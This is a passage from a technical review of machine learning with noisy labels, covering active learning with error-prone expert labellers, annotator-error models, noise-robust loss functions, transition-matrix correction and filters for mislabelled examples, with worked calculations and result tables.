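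*SoQal* compares this rule with two simpler ones. Under an entropy rule, the learner asks the expert when the uncertainty of its prediction exceeds 90% of the maximum. With five classes, and the probability outside the top class spread evenly, the learner asks only when the top class has a probability below about 45%, so a prediction with 50% confidence becomes a pseudo-label. Under the other rule, called ε-greedy, the learner ignores the trace and asks with a probability that falls on a fixed schedule, from 82% at the fifth pass to 14% at the fiftieth.

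To simulate unreliable physicians, the 2022 version flips labels in the unlabelled pool but not the initial labels. It applies uniform random flips in one condition and nearest-neighbour flips in the other, at noise rates from 5% to 80%, and averages the results over five random seeds.

### What the scores say about noise

*SoQal* outperforms the two rival rules in the headline results. With nearest-neighbour flips on the third dataset, its AUC falls from 0.744 at 5% noise to 0.694 at 80%, while the rivals score 0.632 and 0.587 at 80%. The earlier comparison with rivals whose expert never errs comes from the first dataset, where *SoQal* scores about 0.59 at 80% nearest-neighbour flips and the rivals score about 0.50 and 0.52.

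However, these rivals are not hard to beat. The first version of *SoQal* also reports the AUC of a network trained without active learning, which the table compares with the three rules when the expert makes no errors. The ranges cover four ways of choosing examples.

| Dataset | Entropy rule | ε-greedy | *SoQal* | No active learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.496–0.548 | 0.491–0.548 | 0.598–0.646 | 0.577 |
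| 2 | 0.582–0.638 | 0.605–0.643 | 0.648–0.707 | 0.679 |
| 3 | 0.588–0.676 | 0.643–0.673 | 0.720–0.731 | 0.716 |

Both competing methods do worse than no active learning on all three datasets, even with a perfect expert, probably because they use pseudo-labels. On the first dataset, a network that labelled every selected trace itself scored between 0.464 and 0.500, while a network trained with no added traces scored 0.577. A rule that accepts predictions at 50% confidence would add many of these pseudo-labels.

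At 80% noise, the network kept roughly the skill that its initial labels gave it, rather than learning from an expert who was wrong four times in five. On the third dataset, *SoQal* scored 0.694, below the 0.716 reached without active learning, so a hospital with such a physician would have done better to stop asking and train on the initial labels. On the first dataset, *SoQal* scored 0.59, only slightly above the 0.577 reached without active learning, a score that varied by 0.014 between seeds.

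The tolerance limit means a learner can gain little from that expert anyway. With five classes, uniform random flips at 80% are exactly at the limit, so any remaining skill comes from the initial labels or the pseudo-labels. Pseudo-labels alone lowered the score on the first dataset, so the initial labels are the more plausible source. The third dataset has four classes, and there 80% is past the limit for any kind of flip, because the correct label makes up 20% of the answers and at least one wrong label must make up about 27% or more.

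The harm a bad physician can do also depends on how often the program asks for labels. The first version reports that *SoQal* cut requests by up to 35%. If the comparison is with always asking, the physician still labelled at least 65% of the selected traces. By the fortieth pass on the first dataset, the program has selected about 632 traces. At a 65% request rate, the physician labels 411 of them and gets 329 wrong at 80% noise. With the 401 initially labelled traces, the training set has 1,033 traces, of which the physician has mislabelled 32%, before counting wrong pseudo-labels.

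Some differences in the results are too small to interpret. With one way of choosing examples on the first dataset, *SoQal*'s AUC rose from 0.645 with a perfect expert to 0.659 with 5% random flips. The standard deviations across five seeds were 0.015 and 0.014, so the gain is about 1.5 times its standard error, and chance alone often produces a gap of that size. The 0.744 on the third dataset exceeds every score there with a perfect expert, but by at most 0.024, which is within the spread between seeds.

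Such gains are unlikely to come from existing errors in the public datasets, which is the explanation *SoQal* gives. If 500 of 10,000 labels in five classes were already wrong, flipping 5% of all labels at random would change about 25 of the wrong ones, correcting only about six, and would spoil about 475 correct ones.

The exception is at 40% random flips, where *SoQal* fell to 0.549 on the first dataset, below the network that did no active learning, while a rival reached 0.619. That rival scored about 0.1 higher with 40% of the expert's labels flipped than either rival did with a perfect expert. No account of label noise predicts such an improvement. Either the scores vary more than the reported spreads suggest, or wrong labels interact with the pseudo-labels in a way the experiment can't isolate. Either way, the ranking of methods at any single noise rate deserves little weight.

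On the fourth dataset, all three rules scored close to 0.5 even with a perfect expert. *SoQal* attributes this to starting with too few labels. Noise could hardly lower scores that were already near chance, so this dataset can't be used to measure noise tolerance.

The design also leaves out the main danger of active learning, which is that difficult queries can get noisier answers. Both kinds of flip affect every trace with the same probability, so asking about difficult traces doesn't raise the noise rate, whereas it did in the search near the cut-off. Flips are also applied separately to traces from the same patient. Each trace is a segment of a longer recording, and the pool in the first dataset has about 25 per patient. At a 20% noise rate, about 20 of those 25 keep the correct label, and the network can learn from that majority. A doctor who misreads a recording would probably mislabel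 all 25. The 2022 version lists two further omissions: it doesn't model a physician who tires over time, and it assumes a single expert, whereas a clinic may have several with different skills.

### Choosing questions without using the answers

Wrong labels can misdirect later questions only if the choice of questions depends on them. *Variational Adversarial Active Learning* (Sinha, Ebrahimi and Darrell, 2019) describes a method that removes this dependence. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and reconstructs it, on labelled and unlabelled images together. A second network learns to predict from the code whether an image is labelled. The program then asks the expert to label the images that the second network most confidently classifies as unlabelled, since these are the least like the labelled ones.

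Neither network uses the content of any label. If the oracle calls a wolf a fox, the error harms the classifier trained at the end but doesn't change the next batch of questions. The disadvantage is that the program also can't use correct answers to identify which classes the classifier confuses, so it may ask about unusual images that the classifier already gets right.

Sinha and colleagues expect labellers to confuse similar classes, so their noisy oracle makes errors only on certain classes, and only between classes that look alike. This resembles a pair flip more than a nearest-neighbour flip, so the tolerance limit for an affected class ranges from 50% with one look-alike to 80% with four equally likely ones. Classes with no look-alikes keep clean labels, so the overall noise rate is lower than the rate in the affected classes.

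The experiments on CIFAR-10 start with 5,000 labelled photographs and add 2,500 at a time until 20,000 have labels. *SoQal*'s smallest datasets start with about 400 traces. When each class has thousands of labels, the correct ones can outweigh scattered errors that would be serious in a set of 400, so the noise tolerance measured at one scale may not hold at the other.

### Experts who can say "unsure"

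A physician who has to choose a diagnosis will sometimes guess. *SoQal* contrasts its approach with earlier work by Yan and colleagues (2016), in which the labeller may decline to answer. *SoQal* instead asks for a label when the network estimates that its own prediction is likely to be wrong, but only the physician knows whether the trace is unclear to them. If the physician guesses, *SoQal* adds the guess to the training set as if it were certain.

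An expert who declines to label some examples can still help the learner. In the earlier search, the expert mislabelled everything between 47 and 57, and the learner settled at 47. If the expert instead says "unsure" about those examples, the learner can look for both ends of the uncertain strip and place its cut-off halfway between them, at 52, which is correct. This works because the doubt extends equally far on both sides of the correct cut-off. If the expert were unsure from 47 to 62, the halfway point would be 54.5 and the learner would misclassify 2.5% of inputs, half as many as in the earlier search.

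However, an expert who abstains whenever there is any doubt wastes information. By the formula for bits per answer, a guess that is right 55% of the time supplies only 0.007 bits, so little is lost if the expert declines to give it. But an answer that is right 70% of the time supplies 0.12 bits, and one that is right 90% of the time supplies 0.53. Asking for a confidence with each answer would in principle keep this information, if the stated confidence were accurate.

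The choice between asking and pseudo-labelling should also depend on whether the network or the physician is more likely to be right. If the network is right about a certain kind of trace 60% of the time, asking a physician who is right 90% of the time improves the label, while asking one who is right 20% of the time worsens it. *SoQal*'s rule depends only on the network's chance of error. Users can change its threshold to reflect how far they trust the expert, but the main experiments used 0.15. A lower threshold would have switched to the network's labels sooner, which might have worked better in the noisiest conditions.

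### Labellers who see the model's answer

So far the expert's errors have not depended on the model. In practice, labelling programs often show people the model's suggested label, and people may accept it. The model then trains on labels it has influenced.

Staff at a particle detector watch its output in shifts and mark each stretch of data as good or faulty. Suppose that a staff member working alone gives the wrong label 30% of the time. The program shows its prediction, and the staff member accepts it without checking in a fraction f of cases and decides alone in the rest. The label is then correct with probability f + 0.7(1 − f) when the prediction is right, and 0.7(1 − f) when it is wrong.

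With f = 0.5, these probabilities are 85% and 35%. Suppose the model always classifies one type of fault as good data. If the shifters never saw the prediction, 70% of their labels for this fault would be correct, and retraining on enough of them would fix the model. When they do see it, only 35% are correct, so a model that learns the most common label will repeat its mistake after retraining. The shifters will then see the same wrong prediction in the next round, and again only 35% of their labels for this fault will be correct.

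In general the mistake survives if (1 − η)(1 − f) is below one half, where η is the labeller's own noise rate.

| Labeller's own noise rate η | Share of unchecked acceptance above which a mistake survives |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 20% | 38% |
| 30% | 29% |
| 40% | 17% |

Unreliable labellers thus have less room to defer to the model, although they may be the ones most inclined to do so.

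Ordinary quality checks can miss the problem. If the model is correct on 90% of all data and f is 0.5, the display raises the average accuracy of the labels from 70% to 80%, and agreement between shifters and model from 66% to 83%. Both figures improve even though the model can no longer learn to recognise the faults it misses.

Active learning makes deference more harmful because it selects the cases that the model handles badly. If the model is right on only 60% of the selected examples, the shifters label 65% of them correctly, less than the 70% they would achieve alone. Showing a prediction raises label accuracy only where the model is more accurate than the person. A pseudo-label is the extreme case, f = 1, in which nobody checks the prediction.

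Hiding the model's prediction for some examples breaks the loop. Among 100 stretches of data with the missed fault, shifters who can't see the prediction would mark about 70 as faulty, give or take five, which is enough to show that the model is wrong. If the program mixes these blind labels with labels from shifters who saw the prediction, then at f = 0.5 at least 43% of the labels must be blind for the correct answer to be the most common. Training on the blind labels alone avoids the bias but uses fewer labels.

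## Repeated labels, robust losses and filters

A project that can't hire better annotators can limit the effect of their errors by having several people label each example, training with a loss function that is less sensitive to wrong labels, or removing suspicious labels before training. These methods work well against uniform random flips, but much less well when many annotators mislabel the same examples.

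### Majority votes

Suppose three annotators label each example as one of two classes, each is wrong 30% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are wrong on 2.7% of examples (0.3³) and exactly two are wrong on 18.9% (3 × 0.3² × 0.7), so the majority label is wrong on 21.6%. With five annotators, it is wrong on 16.3%.

Now suppose that every annotator mislabels the same 30% of the examples and labels the rest correctly. Each annotator's noise rate is still 30%, but so is the vote's, however many people take part. The annotators also agree on every example, whereas two independent annotators with this noise rate would agree only 58% of the time. High agreement is therefore poor evidence that labels are correct.

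A larger panel can even do worse than one person. Suppose annotators are wrong 60% of the time on a difficult third of the examples and 15% of the time on the rest, which again averages 30%. A majority vote among three is wrong on 25.7% of all examples, and a vote among five on 24.5%. But as the panel grows further, the vote is almost always wrong on the difficult third, so its overall error rate rises and approaches 33.3%.

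With more classes, the effect of voting also depends on which wrong labels annotators choose. Suppose three annotators label ten classes at 60% noise, and the experimenter breaks ties at random. If their errors are uniform random flips, they seldom choose the same wrong label, and the vote is wrong 52% of the time, compared with 60% for a single annotator. If every error goes to the same rival class, two mistaken annotators always agree, and the vote is wrong 65% of the time. Voting helps in the first case because the noise is below the tolerance limit, and harms in the second because the noise is above it.

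Simulations can easily overstate the value of voting. Drawing nearest-neighbour flips separately for each of three simulated annotators makes their errors independent, but three cardiologists who find the same trace confusing would tend to err together.

### Estimating each annotator's errors

A majority vote gives a careful annotator and a careless one the same weight. The Dawid–Skene model, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, instead gives each annotator a separate transition matrix. Nobody knows the matrices or the true classes at the start, so the method estimates them in turn:

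1. Guess the true classes, for instance by majority vote.
2. Estimate each annotator's matrix by comparing their labels with the guesses.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each class for every example.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Suppose annotator A is wrong 10% of the time, while B and C are each wrong 40% of the time. A labels a photograph "cat" and the other two label it "dog". If the classes are equally common, the odds in favour of "cat" are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4 to 1, so the model labels the photograph "cat" with 80% confidence, against the majority vote.

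Noise rates can be estimated from how often annotators agree. With two classes and independent errors that don't depend on the class, twice the agreement rate of two annotators minus 1 equals the product of their values of 1 − 2η, where η is an annotator's noise rate. If A agrees with B and with C 58% of the time, and B agrees with C 52% of the time, the three products are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.64, the square of A's value. A's value is therefore 0.8, so its noise rate is 10%. The negative root would fit equally well, so we also have to assume that annotators are right more often than wrong.

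The calculation goes badly wrong if B and C make the same mistakes. They then agree with each other 100% of the time, while each still agrees with A 58% of the time. Because the model treats agreement as evidence of accuracy, the same algebra gives B and C a noise rate of zero and A, the best annotator, a noise rate of 42%. The model handles pair flips well when each annotator makes them independently, since a matrix describes them exactly, but it cannot represent an example that is difficult for everyone.

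The original model also does not use the examples, only their labels. *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion* (Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) trains a classifier and the annotators' matrices together. For each image, the method multiplies the classifier's class probabilities by an annotator's matrix and compares the result with that annotator's label. This can work even if each image has only one label, because the classifier connects the labels that different people gave to similar images.

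This training has many solutions because different combinations of classifier and annotator errors can predict the same labels. Suppose annotators label 70% of cats and 30% of dogs "cat". The classifier may be perfect and the annotators wrong 30% of the time, or the annotators may be perfect and the classifier right to give each cat a 70% chance of being a cat and each dog a 30% chance. Tanno and colleagues add a penalty on the sum of each matrix's diagonal, which holds the probabilities of correct labels. The sum is 1.4 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the penalty favours the first. They prove that this recovers the true matrices if the model fits the noisy labels exactly and, averaged over annotators, each label is more likely on examples of its own class than on those of any other. The proof assumes that annotators err independently and that their errors depend only on the class.

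Hashmi, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Confident Classifiers in the Presence of Label Noise*, argue that the penalty pushes the estimated matrices away from the condition the proof needs. They let the matrices vary with the image and penalise the classifier for being unsure, which also favours the first account. Because their method attributes all uncertainty to the annotators, it suits images with clear labels, such as photographs of cats, better than electrocardiogram patterns whose boundaries experts dispute.

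### One label each or three

A project with a fixed budget has to choose between labelling many examples once and fewer examples several times. The sample bound for uniform random flips gives a first answer. At 30% noise, labelling each example once requires 1/(1 − 0.6)² = 6.25 times as many examples as noise-free labels would. A majority vote among three labels reduces the noise rate to 21.6% and the multiplier to 3.1, but each example then needs three labels, so the project needs 9.3 times as many labels as it would without noise. With five labels per example, it needs 11 times as many. Labelling each example once is therefore cheaper if new examples cost nothing.

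New examples often cost money to collect, since each may require a scan or a blood test. The last column of the table shows the price of a new example, as a multiple of the price of one label, at which the two plans cost the same. Above that price, three labels per example is the better plan.

| Noise rate | Labels needed, one per example | Labels needed, three per example | Break-even cost of a new example |
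|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 3.4 | 4.1 labels |
| 20% | 2.8 | 4.8 | 1.7 labels |
| 30% | 6.25 | 9.3 | 0.97 labels |
| 40% | 25 | 34.2 | 0.68 labels |

At 30% noise, then, repeated labelling is worthwhile once acquiring an example costs about as much as labelling it. Similarly, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis found in *Get Another Label?* (2008) that repeated labelling doesn't always improve a classifier but can bring a considerable advantage when unlabelled examples aren't free. They also found that relabelling selected examples generally works better than relabelling all of them.

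In *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)* (2014), Lin, Mausam and Weld found that classifiers often do better with single labels, but that relabelling can be very important for some. They say the choice depends on how flexible the classifier is, how accurate the workers are and how large the budget is. A flexible classifier can memorise individual wrong labels, so it gains more from removing them than the bound suggests.

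Knowing who gave each label can help more than collecting repeated labels. In the "hammer–spammer" model, some annotators (hammers) are always right and the rest (spammers) answer at random. With two classes and 40% hammers, the overall noise rate is 30%. A learner that treats all annotators alike needs 6.25 times as many labels as it would with clean data. If it could identify the spammers and discard their labels, it would need only 2.5 times as many, because the 40% of labels that come from hammers are all correct.

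Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, in *Learning From Noisy Singly-Labeled Data* (2017), try to get this benefit without repeating labels. Their method trains a classifier on all the labels, estimates each worker's quality from how often the worker agrees with it, and then retrains the classifier using these estimates. If the first classifier is right 80% of the time, hammers agree with it on 80% of examples and spammers on 50%. After 100 labels per worker, chance moves these figures by only four or five points, so the two groups are easy to tell apart.

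Khetan and colleagues prove that labelling more examples once each is better than labelling fewer examples several times each when worker quality is above a threshold. Below that threshold the result can reverse, presumably because poor labels produce a classifier too inaccurate to estimate worker quality. The comparison also assumes that workers' errors don't depend on the example. If everyone mislabels the same kind of photograph, the classifier learns the mistake and rates workers who share it as reliable, and neither approach recovers the correct label.

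### Penalties that uniform flips cannot bias

A second kind of remedy changes the loss function, the penalty that training minimises. Symmetric losses, whose values against all K possible labels always add up to a constant, withstand uniform random flips up to the tolerance limit. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry proved this in 2017, and Lemire Paquin and colleagues give a short version of the argument.

Describe the noise as redrawing a share p of the labels uniformly from all K classes. A redrawn label is equally likely to be any class, so it adds on average the sum of the losses over all classes, divided by K. Therefore

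noisy loss = (1 − p) × clean loss + (p/K) × sum of losses over all K labels.

If the sum is constant and p is below 1, the noise shrinks the differences between classifiers' losses but doesn't change their order, so the classifier with the lowest noisy loss also has the lowest clean loss.

Cross-entropy, defined as −log u where u is the probability the classifier gives the observed label, is not symmetric. With two classes, the losses for the two possible labels sum to 1.56 (0.36 + 1.20) for a 70% prediction and 4.62 (0.01 + 4.61) for a 99% prediction. The second term of the equation therefore penalises confidence even when it is justified. Jana and Ghosh (2026) note in *rSDNet* that minimising cross-entropy is the same as maximum likelihood estimation, a standard statistical method that is very sensitive to contaminated data.

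This bias need not change the predicted class. A classifier whose predicted probabilities match the share of each label still ranks the correct class first under uniform flips below the limit. Problems arise when the classifier is too restricted to fit one group of examples without fitting another less well, or when a network has enough capacity to memorise individual labels.

Mean absolute error, which for a classifier is 1 − u, is symmetric because the probabilities sum to 1, so the losses over all K labels always sum to K − 1. However, training with it can be very slow. A network computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Under cross-entropy, an example pushes the score of its observed label up with a strength of 1 − u. Under mean absolute error, the strength is u(1 − u). An untrained network with 100 classes gives each class a probability of about 1%,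 so the push is 0.99 under cross-entropy and about 0.01 under mean absolute error. The weak push protects the network from wrong labels that it gives a low probability, but early in training it gives every label a low probability, so correct labels have little effect too.

In the experiments of Lemire Paquin and colleagues, a network trained with mean absolute error on clean CIFAR-10 labels reached 88.8% accuracy, against 93.5% with cross-entropy. With uniform flips at 40%, mean absolute error did better, reaching 84.3% against 69.7%. On clean CIFAR-100 labels, which have ten times as many classes, mean absolute error reached only 16.7%, against 77.3% with cross-entropy.

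### Boosting and random flips

Boosting builds a classifier by adding up simple rules, weighted to reduce a loss. Most boosting methods use a convex loss, one whose curve never bends downwards, because such losses are easy to minimise. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, proved that a broad class of these methods can fail when labels are flipped uniformly at random. For each method in the class and any noise rate between zero and one half, there is a dataset on which the method classifies every example correctly if trained with clean labels, but does no better than a coin toss if trained with labels flipped at that rate.

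Their construction uses only two rules and four positive examples. Each example is a pair of numbers, the outputs of the two rules, and the classifier predicts "positive" if their weighted sum is above zero. The examples are (1, 0), (0.02, 0.1) and two copies of (0.02, −0.02). The first rule alone classifies all four correctly, since its output is always positive.

Suppose 10% of the labels are flipped at random and the classifier minimises the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes. With unlimited copies of each example, the loss is lowest with weights of about 2.5 for the first rule and 9.3 for the second. Each of the two copies of (0.02, −0.02) then has a weighted sum of about −0.14, so the classifier gets half the examples wrong. More data doesn't help, because these weights already minimise the loss for unlimited data.

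The first example causes the problem. Its score rises quickly with the weight of the first rule, and a high score incurs a very large loss whenever the label is flipped, so minimizing the loss keeps that weight small. The score of the example (0.02, 0.1) can then be raised only by increasing the weight of the second rule, which pushes the scores of the last two examples below zero. A learner that counted errors would not have this problem, because it would penalize all mistakes equally, however confident they were.

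One convex loss, the "unhinged" loss, is an exception. Lemire Paquin and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, it is the only symmetric convex loss, apart from scaling and added constants. It is linear, equal to the average score of all the classes minus the score of the observed label. Minimising it on the four examples gives weights in the ratio 1.06 to 0.06 at any noise rate below one half, and these weights classify all four correctly. The loss has no lower bound, so training must limit the size of the scores.

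### What changes when flips depend on the class

For flips that depend on the class, a symmetric loss isn't enough. Ghosh and colleagues also require that the correct label be more probable than each wrong one and that the best classifier have zero loss on clean data. The last condition is demanding because it rules out overlapping classes and classifiers too simple for the task.

This matters with the annotators described earlier, who miss 40% of positives but never mislabel a negative. Suppose one rule misclassifies 10% of the positives and another misclassifies 3% of the negatives. If the classes are equally large, the clean errors are 5% and 1.5%, but the noisy errors are 21% and 21.5%, so the learner picks the worse rule. This happens because the flips make a mistake on a positive add only a fifth as much to the noisy error as a mistake on a negative. A perfect rule would still have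 the lowest noisy error, at 20%.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning*, show how far a loss can depart from symmetry and still tolerate label noise. Their variation ratio is the loss's steepest slope divided by its shallowest, as u, the probability the network gives the label, varies between 0 and 1. The ratio is 1 for mean absolute error and infinite for cross-entropy, whose slope is 1/u in magnitude. Cross-entropy therefore gives the most influence to the labels with the lowest predicted probability, many of which are wrong. Wang, Zhou and colleagues prove that a loss is noise-tolerant if, for every input, its ratio is no greater than the probability of the correct label divided by that of the most common wrong label.

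With ten classes and uniform flips at 40%, this allows a ratio of up to 0.6/0.044 = 13.5. Pair flips at the same noise rate allow only 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. One loss that Wang and colleagues propose, −log(u + a), has a ratio of 1 + 1/a, so a can be as low as 0.08 under uniform flips but must be at least 2 under pair flips. An a that large makes the loss almost a straight line and therefore slow to train. Even 80% uniform noise is less restrictive than 40% pair flips, since it allows a ratio of 2.25.

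Experiments show the same difference. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (Hu and Ma, 2026) compares many losses on CIFAR-100 with three kinds of simulated noise. In the usual class-dependent kind, labels flip from each class to another in its group of five similar classes, much like a pair flip. GCE is a compromise between cross-entropy and mean absolute error, ANL-CE combines several robust terms, and BEF is one of the two losses Hu and Ma propose. The accuracies below are all at 40% noise.

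| Loss | Uniform | Class-dependent | Instance-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 40.0% | 41.8% | 41.9% |
| GCE | 57.5% | 41.9% | 58.0% |
| ANL-CE | 61.8% | 45.5% | 61.3% |
| BEF | 64.6% | 59.2% | 64.6% |

GCE beats cross-entropy by 17 points under uniform flips but does no better under class-dependent ones, where ANL-CE also loses most of its advantage. BEF loses only five points, so a well-designed loss can close much of the gap, at least below the tolerance limit.

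The noise in the instance-dependent column looks surprisingly mild. The generator makes flips depend on the image, but they seem to spread over many wrong classes. On CIFAR-10 at 60% noise, BEF reached 76.1%, compared with 82.6% under uniform flips. That would hardly be possible if similar images all flipped to the same class, because 60% is above the 50% limit for such flips. The term "instance-dependent" therefore doesn't indicate how difficult the noise is, and results with this generator provide little evidence about nearest-neighbour flips.

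The standard class-dependent scheme for CIFAR-10, which Patrini and colleagues introduced, flips labels in only five of the ten classes, so a 40% setting makes 20% of all labels wrong. Hu and Ma report that BEF scored 80.7% at that setting and 90.0% with uniform flips at a true noise rate of 20%. Cross-entropy scored about 74% in both cases.

Training details can matter as much as the loss. Lemire Paquin and colleagues tested a blend of the unhinged loss and mean absolute error on CIFAR-100 with class-dependent flips at 40%. Its accuracy was 42.0% when the step size shrank gradually throughout training and 65.0% when the step size stayed constant until the last 5% of training. The same change raised cross-entropy's accuracy only from 45.5% to 49.1%. Under uniform flips at the same rate, the schedule changed the blend's accuracy by less than two points. They had tuned all the losses on uniform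 noise at 80%, and those settings may not suit other kinds of flip. A ranking of losses under class-dependent noise may therefore reflect the training schedule more than the losses.

Networks can still memorise wrong labels under these losses. Hu and Ma show that accuracy levels off or falls late in training with GCE and another robust loss. A later section covers similar losses adapted to human preference judgements.

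### Correcting with a transition matrix

If the transition matrix is known, a learner can undo its effect. Suppose annotators label 30% of cats "dog" and 10% of dogs "cat". Among a group of similar photographs, 45% have the label "cat". If c is the true share of cats, then

0.7c + 0.1(1 − c) = 0.45,

which gives c = 58%. Most of the labels are "dog", but "cat" is the better prediction.

A program can make this correction while training a neural network. The network predicts the true class, the program multiplies that prediction by the matrix, and the loss compares the result with the observed label. In the example, a prediction of 58% cat becomes 45% "cat", which matches the labels, so training leaves the prediction at 58%. Only the multiplied prediction has to reflect the annotators' mistakes, so the program leaves the matrix out when the network classifies new photographs.

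The method suits pair flips and other class-dependent noise, where symmetric losses work poorly, but it needs an accurate matrix. If the program used a 10% error rate for both classes, the same 45% would give c = 44%, and the prediction would be wrong. Bahri and colleagues note that accurate estimates are hard to get from untrusted labels alone. A small trusted set helps, because the program can estimate the matrix by training a network on the noisy labels and averaging its predictions over the trusted examples of each class.

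Correction also can't restore lost information, and it amplifies sampling error. In the example, a sampling error of one percentage point in the share of "cat" labels becomes an error of 1/0.6 = 1.7 points in c. For two classes with equal noise rates η, the error is multiplied by 1/(1 − 2η), which is the square root of the multiplier in the sample bound and reaches 10 at 45% noise.

A single matrix fails when errors depend on the example. Suppose annotators label three quarters of blurred cats "dog" but few sharp ones, so that 30% of all cats are still labelled "dog". Since only 25% of blurred cats are labelled "cat", the right side of the equation is 0.25 for them. Solving it gives c = 25%, so the corrected classifier still calls them dogs.

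### Removing labels that disagree with their neighbours

Filters try to find mislabelled examples and remove them. Bahri and colleagues propose a filter called deep k-NN, which first trains a preliminary network and represents each example by the network's final scores. It then finds each example's k nearest neighbours in that space, with k = 500 on the larger datasets, and removes the example if its label differs from the most common label among them. A new network is trained on the remaining examples. If some trusted labels are available, they also help determine whether the preliminary network should train on the noisy ones.

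In a dataset with ten classes, a region near the border between cats and dogs might have 70 photographs of cats and 30 of dogs in every 100. Uniform flips at 40% leave about 43 "cat" labels and 21 "dog" labels. The filter keeps the 43 "cat" labels, of which only one or two are wrong.

Pair flips from cat to dog and from dog to fox at the same rate leave 42 "cat" labels, 46 "dog" labels and 12 "fox" labels. The filter keeps the 46 "dog" labels, of which 28 are wrong, and deletes every correctly labelled cat. This raises the noise rate in this region from 40% to 61%. A feature space that separated the two classes better would avoid this, but the preliminary network has to learn that space from the same noisy labels.

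In the uniform case, the filter also removes the 18 dogs with correct labels along with the errors. This follows from Bahri and colleagues' proof for two classes that, under their conditions, the vote agrees with a label exactly when that label is the most probable class for the input. Where classes overlap, true members of the less common class fail the test. The final classifier can still choose the right class, but it will be overconfident near the border between classes.

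Bahri and colleagues treated 5% of CIFAR-10 labels as trusted and added up the test error across their uniform noise settings. The total was 5.03 with the filter, 5.43 with a transition matrix estimated from the trusted labels and 6.74 with no protection. The filter did worse than rival methods on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, when labels in each class were flipped to one fixed other class. In these tests they flipped only half of the selected examples, so the true noise rate was 50% even at the highest setting.

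### Removing labels with a high loss

Other filters use a high loss early in training as a sign of a wrong label, because networks tend to fit shared patterns before they memorise errors. *Co-teaching* trains two networks side by side, each on examples that have a low loss under the other.

The gap in loss between wrong and correct labels depends on where the flips go. With uniform flips at 40%, a ten-class network that has memorised nothing gives a correct label a probability of 60% and a wrong one 4.4%, so the losses are 0.51 and 3.11. With pair flips at the same rate, the wrong label has a probability of 40% and a loss of 0.92. This reduces the gap from 2.6 to 0.4, which ordinary differences in difficulty between photographs can easily hide.

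Hashmi and colleagues make the same point about overlapping losses, and their results agree with it. Their CIFAR-10 comparison includes *Co-teaching*, JoCoR (a related two-network filter), the diagonal penalty of Tanno and colleagues, and their own confidence penalty.

| Method | Uniform flips, 50% | Pair flips, 45% |
|---|---|---|
| *Co-teaching* | 75.7% | 59.0% |
| JoCoR | 76.6% | 67.6% |
| Matrices with diagonal penalty | 77.8% | 75.9% |
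| Matrices with confidence penalty | 80.0% | 83.4% |

The two filters lose 17 and 9 points under pair flips, although the noise rate is lower. The methods that learn a transition matrix lose little or nothing, because a matrix can represent the pair flips that mislead a filter. It is hard to explain why, in the same comparison, *Co-teaching* fell from 75.7% to 19.8% and the confidence penalty from 80.0% to 45.8% when uniform noise rose from 50% to 58%, since the tolerance limit for ten classes is 90%.

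A single loss value is an unreliable sign of a wrong label, because a difficult photograph with a correct label can also have a high loss. In *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) therefore track each example throughout training. After every pass, they measure the entropy of the network's prediction, count it as positive if the prediction matches the label and negative if it doesn't, and add up the results. A difficult example with a correct label usually starts with negative values and later gets positive ones, while the values for a mislabelled example tend to stay negative.

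The program gives a random selection of examples a label that doesn't belong to any real class, and uses their average score as the filter's threshold. These fake labels are unrelated to what the images show. A nevus (a mole) labelled "melanoma" is a more plausible mistake, so it may well score above the threshold, and the filter would then keep it.

Li and colleagues tested eleven methods on three medical datasets, with labels flipped either uniformly or according to a network's confusion matrix. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of removed labels that were wrong with the share of wrong labels removed. The table shows scores at 40% noise for their method, AUM and CORES. AUM tracks how far the observed label's score exceeds that of the best alternative during training, and CORES removes examples with a high loss.

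| Dataset | Flips | Li and colleagues | AUM | CORES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (7 classes) | Uniform | 80.1 | 77.7 | 76.7 |
| Skin lesions (7 classes) | Confusion-based | 75.0 | 64.5 | 62.5 |
| Diabetic eye disease (5 grades) | Uniform | 71.3 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| Diabetic eye disease (5 grades) | Confusion-based | 68.4 | 60.6 | 36.2 |
| Prostate tissue (4 classes) | Uniform | 83.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |
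| Prostate tissue (4 classes) | Confusion-based | 82.0 | 76.1 | 63.1 |

A filter that removed every label would score 57 at this noise rate, since it would catch all the wrong labels and 40% of the labels it removed would be wrong. CORES's score of 36.2 is very poor by comparison. On prostate tissue, the gap between the two kinds of flip is small for two of the three methods, perhaps because uniform flips among four classes are already fairly concentrated.

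The confusion-based flips may be spread more evenly across the wrong classes than their name suggests. Li and colleagues make the share of each wrong label proportional to the exponential of its entry in the confusion matrix. If the entries are counts of images, nearly all the flips go to a single class. If they are fractions between 0 and 1, the most confusable class gets at most 2.7 times as many flips as the least confusable one, and pure pair flips could produce a larger gap than the one in the table.

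Low noise rates are also difficult because a filter can remove as many correct labels as wrong ones. At 10% confusion-based noise on skin lesions, the best F1 score was 47.8. If the filter removed as many labels as were wrong, about 1,000 of the 10,015, it would discard about 520 correct labels and leave about 520 wrong ones. The noise rate would fall from 10% to about 6%, but many of the correct examples lost would probably be unusual cases, which are the most useful for training a classifier.

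Sending suspicious examples to a person instead of deleting them, as Bahri and colleagues suggest, avoids this loss. They also suggest showing the annotator a new label based on the neighbours, but this brings back the risk that people accept the program's answer without checking. Neither step helps with errors that fill a whole region. If annotators have labelled every poodle "cat", each poodle's label matches its neighbours' labels and its loss is soon low, so the filter never sends one back for checking.

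## How simulated flips compare with real human errors

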